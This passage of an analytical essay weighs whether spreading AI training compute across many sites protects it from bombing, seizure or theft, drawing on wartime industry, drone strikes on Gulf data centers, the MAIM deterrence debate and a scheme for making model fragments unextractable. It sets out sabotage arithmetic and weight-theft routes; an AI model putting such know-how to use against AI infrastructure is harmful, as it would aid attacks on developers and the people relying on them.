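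The result also depends on the network's size and on how its parts fail. According to History of Computer Communications, Baran found that a network had to be about 15 to 20 stations wide before it became this robust. *On Distributed Communications Networks* (Baran 1962) explains that the benefit of adding elements grows exponentially only if their failures are roughly independent. Three links that are each down a tenth of the time will all be down at once a thousandth of the time if they fail independently, but if they run through the same trench, one excavator can cut all three.

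Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster would do poorly on Baran's measure. Its 23 sites form a ring with 23 links, only one more than the minimum needed to connect them, so two cuts would split it. Level three would take 66 links. If the extra links had the same average length and capacity, the network would cost about $11 billion, including optical modules at the illustrative price used earlier. Redundancy is therefore affordable, since the whole network would cost just under 5% as much as the buildings and racks. But Baran's threshold may not hold for 23 sites, which is far fewer than his 324.

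Adding links also cannot replace lost sites. Baran's stations mainly relayed messages, and a message that took a detour was as good as any other. Training sites do the computing, so if an attack destroys 40% of the compute, the developer is left with 60% even if the surviving sites are perfectly connected.

### What carries over to compute

Spare capacity carries over best from territory to compute, followed by retreat, which is possible for model weights but barely possible for chips. Concealment works only for small sites. Successive barriers are useful but have little to do with dispersal, and compute cannot counterattack on its own.

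A campus cannot retreat, and distance protects it only while it is out of the attacker's range. The German aircraft manufacturer Focke-Wulf moved production east of Berlin after British raids in 1940 and 1941, and Messerschmitt believed until 1943 that its main plants were too far away to bomb. These plants were safe only until the Allies had more bases and long-range fighter escorts. Clausewitz's mechanism doesn't apply either, because an attacker using missiles does not have to garrison the country they fly over.

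A developer could in theory load chips onto trucks, as the Soviets loaded machine tools onto trains. But the chips would need a building with enough power and cooling at the other end, and in the United States a large new grid connection takes years. Rebuilding on the same site could be faster if its grid connection survived, though the owner would probably salvage less equipment than the owner of a bombed factory. German machine tools often survived bombing when the building around them collapsed, but fire ruined their motors and electrical controls. A data center contains little except electrical equipment.

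The weights are much easier to move. A link of 5 gigabits per second, like the fastest in Google DeepMind's test across four regions, would copy the weights of a model the size of DeepSeek v3 in 36 minutes. To resume training, the developer also needs the two running averages that the standard training method keeps for each weight. At 32 bits per number, the weights and averages together take up 8 terabytes and would take 3.6 hours to copy. For a model with 72 trillion weights, copying both would take 16 days over that link, but 17 seconds at the 400 terabits per second that Microsoft reports for its network.

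The developer must copy the model to another site before the attack, and loses any training done since the last copy. Each copy also gives thieves another opportunity to steal the model. After the attack, the developer's use of the copy depends on the machines that remain. A modest cluster can run a finished model for some users, but continuing a frontier training run at the same speed requires another campus of similar size.

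That makes spare capacity decisive. Germany could add a second shift, but data centers already run day and night. They can free capacity only if someone is willing to stop other work, such as research experiments or answering users. Even the largest campus is a small part of the world's compute, so the world has plenty of capacity to free, but a single company may not. If Anthropic had lost New Carlisle at the end of 2025, it would have lost nearly half of its compute and needed other owners to free capacity for it.

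Such a transfer requires interchangeable parts and someone with the authority to move them. In May 1944 bombs destroyed the Posen plant that was Focke-Wulf's only source of tail assemblies. A German committee responsible for all makers of the aircraft diverted identical parts from the reserves of two other companies, and assembly continued. Compute is often not interchangeable in this way. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's chips and Abilene on Nvidia's, and engineers have to adapt a training program before it runs well on a different type. A developer that wants other sites as a reserve should have its software working there in advance.

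How the developer divides the work determines whether dispersed training depends on its links as badly as German industry depended on railways. With data parallelism, a site resembles a factory that builds complete aircraft, and a method like Decoupled DiLoCo lets it train alone for a while when its link fails. With pipeline parallelism, a site resembles a plant that makes only wings and is useless without the other plants. In the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages, so losing them would have stopped training no matter how many outside participants remained.

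Hiding a campus's compute by dispersing it would require splitting it into far more pieces than Germany split its factories into. Saur's program turned each main plant into about 11 small ones. Dividing Colossus 2 into 11 sites would leave over 110 megawatts of IT power at each. Huawei's operating buildings in Horinger, which together are not much larger than one of those sites, were identified from satellite photographs alone. A few servers in an ordinary office building are much harder to spot from above, but they still have internet addresses and electricity bills, which make them harder to hide from police than from bombers.

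Layers of defense protect only the site where they are built. Air defenses, thick walls and backup generators make a campus harder to knock out, but an attacker aiming at New Carlisle does not have to get past Abilene first. Additional sites help the defender by providing alternatives if one is lost. If a government spreads a fixed number of air defense batteries over more sites, it gets something close to Clausewitz's cordon, with each site thinly defended. Concentrating the batteries does not guarantee protection either, as Leuna showed.

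Compute also cannot strike back, so any counterattack must come from armed forces or from a government's other means of pressure. Surviving compute could support them, but only if they have everything else they need. Germany accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, but its air generals said they had 80 operational planes in France to oppose the Allied landings. The air force had been losing planes and experienced pilots to Allied escort fighters faster than it could replace them, and fuel ran short soon afterwards.

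## Is dispersed compute harder to destroy?

On March 1, 2026, in the first days of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The three sites were cloud facilities, which rent out general computing and storage. No known attack has hit a gigawatt training campus, so the Amazon case is the best evidence of what happens to a data center and its backups in a war.

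### What failed in the Gulf

Amazon groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three availability zones. Each zone has its own power, cooling and network connections, so the others can take over if it fails. All zones in a region lie within 100 km of each other, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). The attack put two of the three UAE zones out of action, along with one in Bahrain. heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones* counts 25 services interrupted and 34 others affected. Three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem had outages, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026).

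The third UAE zone kept working, but Amazon had designed the region to survive the loss of only one zone, and one zone may not have enough capacity for the work of three. That design makes sense for fires and power cuts. If each zone had a 1% chance of failing in any month, and the failures were independent, two or more zones would fail in the same month about once in 280 years. That calculation doesn't apply in a war where the same drones can reach every zone, because the failures are no longer independent.

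Distant backups worked much better. Amazon said that by September most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Christian notes that some banks, hospitals and government agencies could not do this because the law required them to keep their data inside the country. Spreading data across jurisdictions therefore protected customers when spreading it across sites within the UAE did not. Moving to another company's data centers in the Gulf would probably have helped little, since Iran also named 18 American technology companies as targets, according to The Next Web (2026).

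Repairs took far longer than after a normal outage. Amazon reported progress in the UAE two days after the attack, but at the end of April it still expected to need several months. *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that 37 services in the UAE were disrupted. In mid-September Amazon stopped trying to recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, though it was still working on the other two zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company is replacing the damaged infrastructure and promises an update on restoring services "in the coming months".

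Not all of that delay was due to damage from the first attack. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* describes further strikes, the last in early April. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nobody has confirmed this, and TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) points out that the region had already been offline for months.

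For AI training, the main lesson of the case is about location, since it shows that backups 100 km apart can fail together. It also shows that a data center can stay out of service for more than six months. It is much weaker evidence of how badly a similar attack would damage a gigawatt campus, because Amazon has not published how large the damaged sites were or how much of their equipment survived.

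A developer with copies of its weights elsewhere would lose less data than Amazon's customers did, but would have more trouble replacing the lost capacity. Those customers could move to other regions because there was room. Justin Copie, whose company sells Amazon's services, told Haranas that people underestimate how scarce compute is, though he has an interest in Amazon building more of it.

Attacks in Russia came closer to AI training. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex data centers within a week, and then one belonging to Sberbank, the country's largest bank. The three Yandex sites housed all of the company's working supercomputers, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, so spreading the machines over three places did not keep any of those places out of reach. Neither company has said whether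 any supercomputer was damaged. The sites are small by American standards. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* gives one of them a capacity of 63 megawatts, about a twentieth of the IT power of Colossus 2.

### One campus against 23 sites

The arithmetic is easiest with accidents, which strike sites independently. Suppose that each site has a 10% chance of being knocked out during a training run. If the developer uses a single campus, the run stops with a probability of 10%. If it spreads the same compute equally over 23 sites, as in Epoch AI's hypothetical network, the chance of losing at least one is:

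1 − 0.9²³ ≈ 0.91

The expected loss of capacity is 10% for both the campus and the network. On average, 2.3 of the network's 23 equally sized sites fail. Dispersal changes how the losses are distributed: the campus loses everything or nothing, while the network usually loses a small share. There is a 93% chance that at least 19 sites survive, and the chance of losing half or more is about one in two million.

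Whether this helps depends on what the training software does when a site disappears.

| Arrangement | Chance that training stops | Average share of the compute still training |
|---|---|---|
| One campus | 10% | 90% |
| 23 sites, all of them required | 91% | 9% |
| 23 sites, training continues on any that survive | practically zero | 90% |

Synchronous training is therefore more fragile when dispersed if it needs every site, but losing one may stop it only briefly. With data parallelism, the developer can drop the lost site, restart from the last common state and continue on the remaining 22. If each restart took a day, losing 2.3 sites would delay training by just over two days, and training would then run more slowly. Google's software already recovers from chip failures in tens of seconds, though perhaps only over short distances, and Decoupled DiLoCo avoids the restart altogether.

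With pipeline parallelism between sites, each site holds different layers of the model, so a developer that loses a site has to reload that site's layers from a saved copy onto machines that were doing something else before training can resume.

Intact sites can also be cut off from the rest of the network. If a destroyed site takes its network equipment with it, losing any two non-adjacent sites splits Epoch AI's ring. With a 10% chance of losing each site, the ring splits about two times in three. When exactly two sites fail and the ring splits, the larger piece contains on average 16 of the 21 surviving sites. Each piece could continue training its own copy of the model, but the copies would diverge. Extra links between sites would prevent most of these splits.

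### What an attacker has to do

Accidents don't choose their targets, but attackers do, and they can keep going until they have done enough damage. How much is enough depends on the aim. If a run would take 100 days on all 23 sites and can continue on any of them, then:

duration = 100 days × 23 ÷ surviving sites

Losing two sites at the start lengthens the run to 110 days, which few attackers would consider worth a war. Delaying it by about a year means destroying 18 sites, since the remaining five would take 460 days. The table compares the chances of achieving this with one attack per site and of disabling a single campus with one attack:

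| Chance that each attack succeeds | One campus disabled | At least 18 of 23 sites disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 27% |
| 80% | 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% |

Dispersal is an excellent defense against an attacker whose operations often fail, but it protects against one whose operations nearly always succeed only by requiring 23 attacks. In the last row, the attacker is even more likely to succeed than against a single campus, because one failed operation no longer means the whole plan fails. The table also leaves out second attempts, which would favor the attacker, and replacement compute, which would favor the developer.

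Those 23 attacks may cost less than 23 times as much as one. Each site adds a fixed cost for finding it and getting past its defenses, but the cost of destroying the buildings is the same whether they stand together or apart. The benefit of dispersal therefore depends heavily on how hard each site is to reach. Suppose the compute fills 100 buildings, and destroying one building costs one unit. If reaching a site costs ten units, destroying everything costs 110 units at a single campus and 330 at 23 sites, which is three times as much. If reaching a site costs only one unit, the totals are 101 and 123, and dispersal raises the attacker's cost by about a fifth.

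Each site would also remain a very valuable target. The buildings and racks in Epoch AI's example cost $240 billion, or over $10 billion per site. Even if an attack on one site cost $100 million, an illustrative figure, attacking all 23 would cost about 1% of that total, which a state at war might well accept. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, found that Iran's target list had grown to 29 technology facilities in four countries by March 2026. Listing facilities is much easier than destroying them, but a government can evidently plan attacks on as many as 23 sites.

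To make attacks clearly uneconomical, a developer would have to divide the compute among hundreds or thousands of small sites, then either rely on methods such as DiLoCo or pay for much more fiber. Experiments with many participants suggest a heavy loss of quality. Most of the military benefit of dispersal requires more sites than anyone has yet used to train a frontier model.

### When sites fail together

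All of this assumed that one site's fate does not affect another's. Engineers call a single event that disables several supposedly independent sites a common-cause failure, and even a small chance of one limits what dispersal can achieve. Let c be the probability of an event that disables every site, and q the probability that a site fails for reasons of its own. With n sites:

chance of losing everything = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

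Throughout the table, each site's total chance of failing stays at 10%, but a growing share of that chance comes from the shared event.

| Sites | No shared event | Shared event with 1% probability | Shared event with 5% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 23 | practically zero | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Adding a second site provides most of the benefit. If there is even a 1% chance that one event destroys every site, adding more than three barely reduces the risk of total loss, though it still reduces the size of partial losses. A developer with three sites would do better to give them separate dependencies than to build twenty more that share the same dependencies.

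Epoch AI's 23 sites would share several dependencies. Their gas plants belong to one interconnected grid, and some probably draw on the same pipelines. On-site generation would help in a grid failure but not in a gas shortage. Long-distance fiber also often follows shared routes. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that 17 submarine cables carrying most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa pass through the Red Sea.

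Software is probably the most serious shared dependency, because distance between sites doesn't protect them from faulty or corrupted software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. Chan writes that Amazon's past software failures caused global outages, while the drone strikes caused mostly local ones. An attacker who could corrupt the program that all 23 sites run would not need physical access to any of them. The damage might also take longer to notice than physical damage, since a training run can continue while producing a bad model.

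Some training methods add another dependency. In Decoupled DiLoCo, every learner relies on the syncer. The developer can limit this weakness by keeping a second syncer ready at another site, and the learners can train alone for a while until it takes over. But the spare must receive regular copies of the shared weights and the outer optimizer's records, or the run falls back to an older state.

Spreading compute over more owners removes some common causes of failure, such as the bankruptcy of the only owner or a mistake in one company's network, but not others. The participants in Covenant-72B owned their machines separately, but they all relied on one training program, one payment system and one validator's saved copies. An attacker can also join an open network, which is easier than breaking into a campus.

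### Protecting sites instead of multiplying them

The UAE is considering both dispersal and stronger protection. It had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi, with Stargate UAE as its first phase. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the first gigawatt would go ahead in one place with extra protection, but that the government would probably build the rest as a network of data centers across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The government was also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, more backup power and cooling, and underground construction.

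The report relies on anonymous sources, who could not say how close the plan was to being final or what it would cost. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned. The war may also have made customers more cautious. OpenAI was expected to use a fifth of the 5-gigawatt complex but had not signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

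A network of sites within the UAE would have the same weakness as Amazon's zones, on a larger scale. The country is small, so an attacker that can reach one part of it can probably reach the others. More sites would force Iran to use more weapons, but a backup on another continent would do more to keep a customer's work going through a long war.

Existing data centers have little protection against attack from the air. Chan reports that Amazon's guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders. Kahn quotes Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy for the US National Security Council and suggested to the Guardian that data centers in the Middle East may need missile defense.

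Air defense is expensive and scarce, so it is easier to protect compute concentrated at a few sites. Suppose a government can defend three sites well enough to cut each one's risk of destruction from 10% to 2%. If those sites hold all the compute, the expected loss is 2%. If the compute is spread over 23 sites, with only three of them protected, the expected loss is 9%. But the three-site arrangement has a 6% chance of losing at least a third of the compute, compared with about one in 2,000 for the 23 sites. A company that wants to finish its training runs on schedule should therefore prefer the three defended campuses, while a government that fears a sudden collapse in capacity might reasonably choose the 23 sites.

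This comparison favors the defended campuses because it treats the risk to each as fixed. Three sites that hold all of a country's AI compute would attract far more attacks than three out of 23 sites would, and repeated attacks wear down even strong defenses, as happened at the German fuel plant in Leuna.

Storing a model underground is much easier than training one there. A gigawatt of chips gives off a gigawatt of heat, which has to reach the surface, so a buried training campus still depends on exposed cooling systems. Everything needed to resume training a model the size of DeepSeek v3, however, fits on a few disks. The UAE's idea of putting its most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains is therefore more practical than putting a whole campus there.

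Distance protects a campus from some attackers, and one in Texas is at little risk from the drones that struck the Gulf. But distance does not protect against cyberattacks or sabotage by insiders, and a rival with intercontinental missiles can reach any site on land. Building away from military targets also helps, though this is harder now that armed forces use commercial clouds. American forces run some of their work on Amazon's cloud, and Iran gave this as its reason for striking the site in Bahrain.

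A Russian decree of August 2026 puts pressure on owners by letting the state take over the administration of facilities they protect poorly. After the October attacks, Sberbank reported no disruption, while Yandex's taxi and delivery services suffered. Some Russian commentators credited Sberbank's better protection. The comparison is weak evidence that protection helped, because Sberbank's most advanced working supercomputer is in Moscow and the site that the drones struck was due to receive a new one only in 2027. The bank may have had enough capacity elsewhere.

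### Vulnerability as a way to keep the peace

Some strategists want large AI projects to remain vulnerable. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

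Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, might be able to dominate all others. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, so they would sabotage such a project before it succeeded. They could start with espionage and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centers if nothing else worked. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence, so it holds back. In their view, the major powers are already roughly in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, and build large data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

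The scheme works only if rivals can see a dangerous project, can stop it in time, and can credibly threaten to do so. Giant campuses partly meet the first condition because they are visible in satellite images. But the images do not show what the chips are doing, so a campus serving chatbot users looks much like one training the next model. Stopping a project in time depends on the campus being fragile enough to disable and too large to replace quickly.

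Dispersal strengthens nuclear deterrence but weakens MAIM. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening punishment after an attack, so each side hides and scatters its weapons to make sure that enough survive. A submarine at sea, for example, makes a surprise attack less attractive without threatening the other side's ability to retaliate. MAIM works by preventing an AI project from succeeding, so it fails if a state hides or scatters its compute and its rivals can no longer stop the project.

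Dispersal would also make a first strike less tempting. A rival considering an attack might reason as follows:

attack if (chance of stopping the project) × (harm avoided) > (cost of the attack and the war that follows)

Suppose the rival thinks the harm avoided by a successful attack would be ten times the attack's cost. If an attack on a single campus has a 50% chance of disabling it, the expected benefit is five times the cost. Against 23 sites, the same quality of attack has a 0.5% chance of causing a year's delay, so the expected benefit is only a twentieth of the cost. If the attack on each site has an 80% chance of success, attacking looks worthwhile in both cases.

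Dispersal makes sabotage less likely to work, which reduces the temptation to strike first but also weakens the fear of sabotage that restrains rivals. Dispersal therefore does harm if the main danger is a reckless race to superintelligence, but helps if the main danger is a war that starts with a mistaken attack on an ordinary data center.

Dispersal could be most dangerous while it is under way. New sites take years to build, and their construction would be visible to satellites. A rival that expected to lose its chance of sabotage would therefore have a reason to act before the sites were finished.

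Spreading compute across about 23 sites would do little to prevent cyberattacks, since all the sites would run the same software under one developer. It would also do little for secrecy, because sites that large are still visible from space. Dispersal would therefore weaken the threat of a physical strike more than the threat of covert sabotage. That is partly good for MAIM, which is supposed to begin with covert measures, but a rival would have fewer ways to escalate if those measures failed.

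In proposing MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry especially about AI systems that carry out AI research largely by themselves and so improve very quickly. Such projects might also be easier to disperse than ordinary training, because much of the work would be inference, with many copies of a model writing code and analyzing results. A developer could run these copies at any site with spare chips, mixed in with work for customers. Experiments that train large models would still need tightly linked hardware, so sabotaging that hardware could slow the research but might not stop it.

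### The critics of MAIM and their strongest points

Within weeks, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND responded with *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), which questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence and warns that a policy of preventive sabotage could make conflict more likely. Nuclear history supports part of their concern. States have seldom attacked each other's nuclear programs, and Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 appears to have led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret weapons program. An attack on a training campus could have the same effect and push whatever survived into smaller, better hidden sites.

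David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, shares the goal of preventing it but doubts that MAIM would work as described. His *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks whether the proposal meets the usual conditions for deterrence. A threat to act against a bid for superintelligence is too vague if nobody can say when one begins. Rivals may also act too late if AI research speeds up so much that a project goes from warning signs to success before they have decided what to do. He therefore wants clearer limits that apply earlier.

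Dispersal makes the problem of late action worse. Disabling 18 sites takes more preparation than disabling a single campus, so a rival would have to decide sooner, when the evidence was weaker. An early limit would be easier to enforce if it applied to something visible, such as the size of a campus or the number of linked sites, but it would also catch many projects that pose no danger.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that MAIM depends on three conditions. A state such as China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, it must be willing to sabotage the project, and the United States must back down when threatened. If each condition had a 70% chance of being true, an illustrative figure, the chance of all three being true would be only about a third. The last condition seems especially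 doubtful when the target is easy to disperse or defend, because the United States could do that instead of backing down.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that rivals don't need perfect knowledge of a project, since espionage can reveal a great deal, and that some ambiguity about the limit can encourage caution. They also want critics to compare MAIM with alternatives such as an unrestrained race, instead of with perfect deterrence. The argument about espionage is persuasive while AI companies remain poorly secured against foreign governments, but it mainly concerns what rivals know. Even if spies discovered the location and purpose of all 23 sites, the attacker would still have to disable most of them.

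The Gulf war is a limited test of how governments react to such threats. In April 2026 an Iranian general threatened to destroy Stargate UAE if the United States attacked Iran's civilian infrastructure. The threat did not prevent the fighting from resuming in July. By then Iran had shown that it could put data centers out of service for months, so the threat probably did not fail because Iran lacked the capability. But the threat concerned the conduct of a war, and the United States had much more at stake than one data center, so this is weak evidence about whether such threats would deter an AI project in peacetime.

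The UAE's response is more relevant. After an open threat to its largest AI project, it began planning to spread out, bury and defend its data centers, and nothing suggests that it considered giving them up. Other governments would probably do the same, and each step would make sabotage harder. A stable version of MAIM would therefore need an agreement to limit dispersal and hardening. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, when they agreed to leave most of their territory undefended against each other's missiles. An equivalent for AI would require states to keep their largest training runs at a few known and lightly defended campuses, which would also expose the runs to attackers outside the agreement.

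## Is dispersed compute harder to seize or switch off?

Bombing a campus denies it to its owner, but someone who seizes one usually wants to use what is inside. The chips can still run computations, and the weights spare the taker the cost of training a model. Control of the organization is also valuable because it brings the staff, code and data, without which a captured campus may be hard to use.

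Dispersal affects chips, model weights and command differently. If a company splits its chips equally among ten sites and someone seizes one site, the company loses a tenth of its chips. If every site also holds a full copy of the weights, whoever seizes that site gets the entire model. Command usually sits in one head office no matter how many sites the company has.

### A government on its own soil

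A government rarely has to send anyone to the data centers. It can serve an order on the owner, whose staff carry it out at every site. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman tried to head off a strike by ordering the commerce secretary to take over most of the American steel industry. The mills belonged to dozens of companies and stood in many states, so the secretary told the company presidents to keep running them for the government. The distance between the mills gave the owners no protection, and the seizure ended because the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that Truman had no authority to order it.

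AI compute has fewer owners than steel had. One government order would cover all 23 sites in Epoch AI's hypothetical network, and five would cover the American companies that own 71% of the world's AI compute. Spreading compute over more owners slows a government down, but networks with many owners have so far had little compute to seize. Covenant-72B's network, for example, used at most 160 chips at a time.

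Sites abroad are a more serious obstacle. The American government could order OpenAI to stop using Stargate UAE, but it could not send marshals to Abu Dhabi to seize chips that belong to the Emirati company G42. Borders protect model weights less well than chips, because under the CLOUD Act of 2018 American courts can order American cloud companies to hand over data they control, even when the servers are in another country.

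Taking formal control of a network is easy, but keeping control in practice is hard because the engineers can resign. The first model from Covenant-72B's network after the original team left was about an eighth the size of Covenant-72B, a rough indication of how much the network depended on that team.

### A campus in another country

Each additional country adds a government that can seize the compute on its territory. The most prominent case is Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt campus that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the largest such deployment outside the United States. According to The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in America in return for American chips. In late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts were still due to start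 running that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), an American rule in force since July, allows Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies to receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a license. Everyone else there needs one. The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, and they must apply to keep it unless they "become U.S. companies" by then. The rule doesn't define that phrase, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out. In September G42 was in early talks about taking on an American majority shareholder or founding a new company in the United States but had decided nothing, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026).

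The Emirati state hardly needs to seize these chips, because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company that owns them. The American rule might not prevent a transfer either. Emirati ministries, including the defense ministry, are themselves approved recipients, so as the rule is written, G42 could pass chips to them without a license. Separate American restrictions on particular uses and users would still apply.

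The main restraint on the host is what it would lose afterwards. The first gigawatt costs about $30 billion. If the other four cost the same, a UAE that took over the finished part against American wishes would gain $30 billion worth of equipment and put $120 billion worth at risk. It would also expose its direct investment in the United States to retaliation. The rule's preamble values that investment at over $1 trillion, more than 30 times the cost of the first gigawatt.

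This restraint should weaken as the campus fills up, because fewer chips will remain to be delivered. Oil companies experienced this in the 1970s, when Gulf states took over fields that foreigners had developed, and the wells kept producing. Chips lose value faster than oil fields do. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps tripling every year, a seized cluster that holds 1% of it will hold about 0.1% two years later. The host may also gain less than it expects if the manufacturer or owner can disable the chips remotely.

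Critics of the July rule worry more about China gaining the use of the chips than about seizure. Senator Elizabeth Warren objects that G42 gets license-free access despite concerns about diversion to China (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the rule also ends the debate inside the administration that individual licenses used to cause. But the chief executive of Core42, one of the companies that benefit, says the rule will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

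A foreign state can also rent compute that it cannot seize. In November the United States restricted chip sales to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargoes and required licenses for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

A developer that distrusts one host can divide its compute among several. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain, for example, is going ahead with plans for more than 6 gigawatts despite the war, as Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports. Suppose a company splits its chips equally among five countries, and each government independently has a 2% chance of seizing its share in a given year. The company will almost certainly never lose everything at once. But the chance that at least one government acts is:

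1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

If every site holds the full model, that 10% is also the chance that at least one government obtains it, compared with 2% for a company with a single host country. Dividing compute among countries therefore makes much more sense for a developer whose main fear is losing capacity rather than losing the model.

### A thief, and what each site holds

A thief who steals a truckload of chips gets a tiny fraction of a campus's chips. A model's weights are far easier to carry. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up one terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

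With data parallelism, every site has a full copy of the model's weights, so each additional site is another place to steal the model from. If each of 23 sites has a 1% chance of having its copy stolen during a run, the chance of at least one theft is 21%. To bring the total down to 1%, the developer would have to reduce the risk at each site to about 1 in 2,300.

That calculation treats the risks at different sites as independent, which overstates the effect of adding sites. A thief who steals an administrator's password may be able to reach every site through the company's network, so having 23 sites adds little to this risk. Extra sites matter more for burglary, bribery and other attacks that need someone in the building.

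Work on securing model weights favors concentration. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, describes 38 ways to steal a model. It advises developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Running one model at 23 sites makes both steps harder.

For large sites, the cost of guards is a poor reason to concentrate compute. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so a site with ten posts needs 50 guards, and 23 such sites need 1,150. At an illustrative $100,000 per guard, that comes to $115 million a year, compared with $240 billion for the buildings and hardware. A thousand small sites with 50 guards each would cost $5 billion a year to guard. Trust is a harder problem than cost, because each site also needs technicians who can open the machines,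 and any of them could be a spy.

Encryption can make a stolen machine less useful. Some AI chips can keep weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, so a technician who copies the disks gets nothing readable. But researchers have broken related protections on servers they could physically tamper with, and a government that has seized the building has the same access and plenty of time.

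### Are fragments of a model useless?

With pipeline parallelism, each site holds only some of the model's layers, and Pluralis Research hopes to build a business on this. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, proposed paying the participants in a training network with shares in the finished model. The shares would be worthless if anyone could take the weights and serve the model more cheaply from one data center. Long therefore set the demanding standard that no group should be able to extract a usable model without using more compute than training one from scratch would take.

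Splitting a model into fragments does not by itself prevent theft, because a patient thief can collect them. Suppose a network splits a model into seven stages and assigns each newcomer to one at random. A thief who keeps leaving and rejoining under new names will need about 18 attempts on average to collect all seven. Pieces taken in different weeks of training will not match exactly, because the weights are still changing, but after training the weights stay fixed and the pieces fit together.

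The later Pluralis paper *Unextractable Protocol Models* tries to stop this by making the pieces go out of date. At intervals, each stage picks a random transformation T, applies it to its own outgoing weights V, and sends it to the next stage, which applies the reverse to its incoming weights U:

V × T × T⁻¹ × U = V × U

The model as a whole still computes the same thing. Suppose the transformation were a single number, and on Monday the first stage doubled its output while the second halved its input. On Tuesday they multiply and divide by a further 3, making the factors 6 and one sixth. A thief who combined Monday's first stage with Tuesday's second would get results a third of the right size. The real transformations are random rotations in thousands of dimensions, and both stages delete them after use. Newcomers also have to wait long enough that they cannot hold neighboring stages at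 consecutive steps.

The scheme added little overhead in tests. Transforming the weights every 30 seconds slowed a finished model by about 3% and used 10% more memory, and the slowdown during training was 1.6%. To test whether mismatched pieces would be useful, the team transformed a one-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2 and joined layers taken at different times. The resulting model performed about as badly as one with random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the compute needed to reach that level from scratch.

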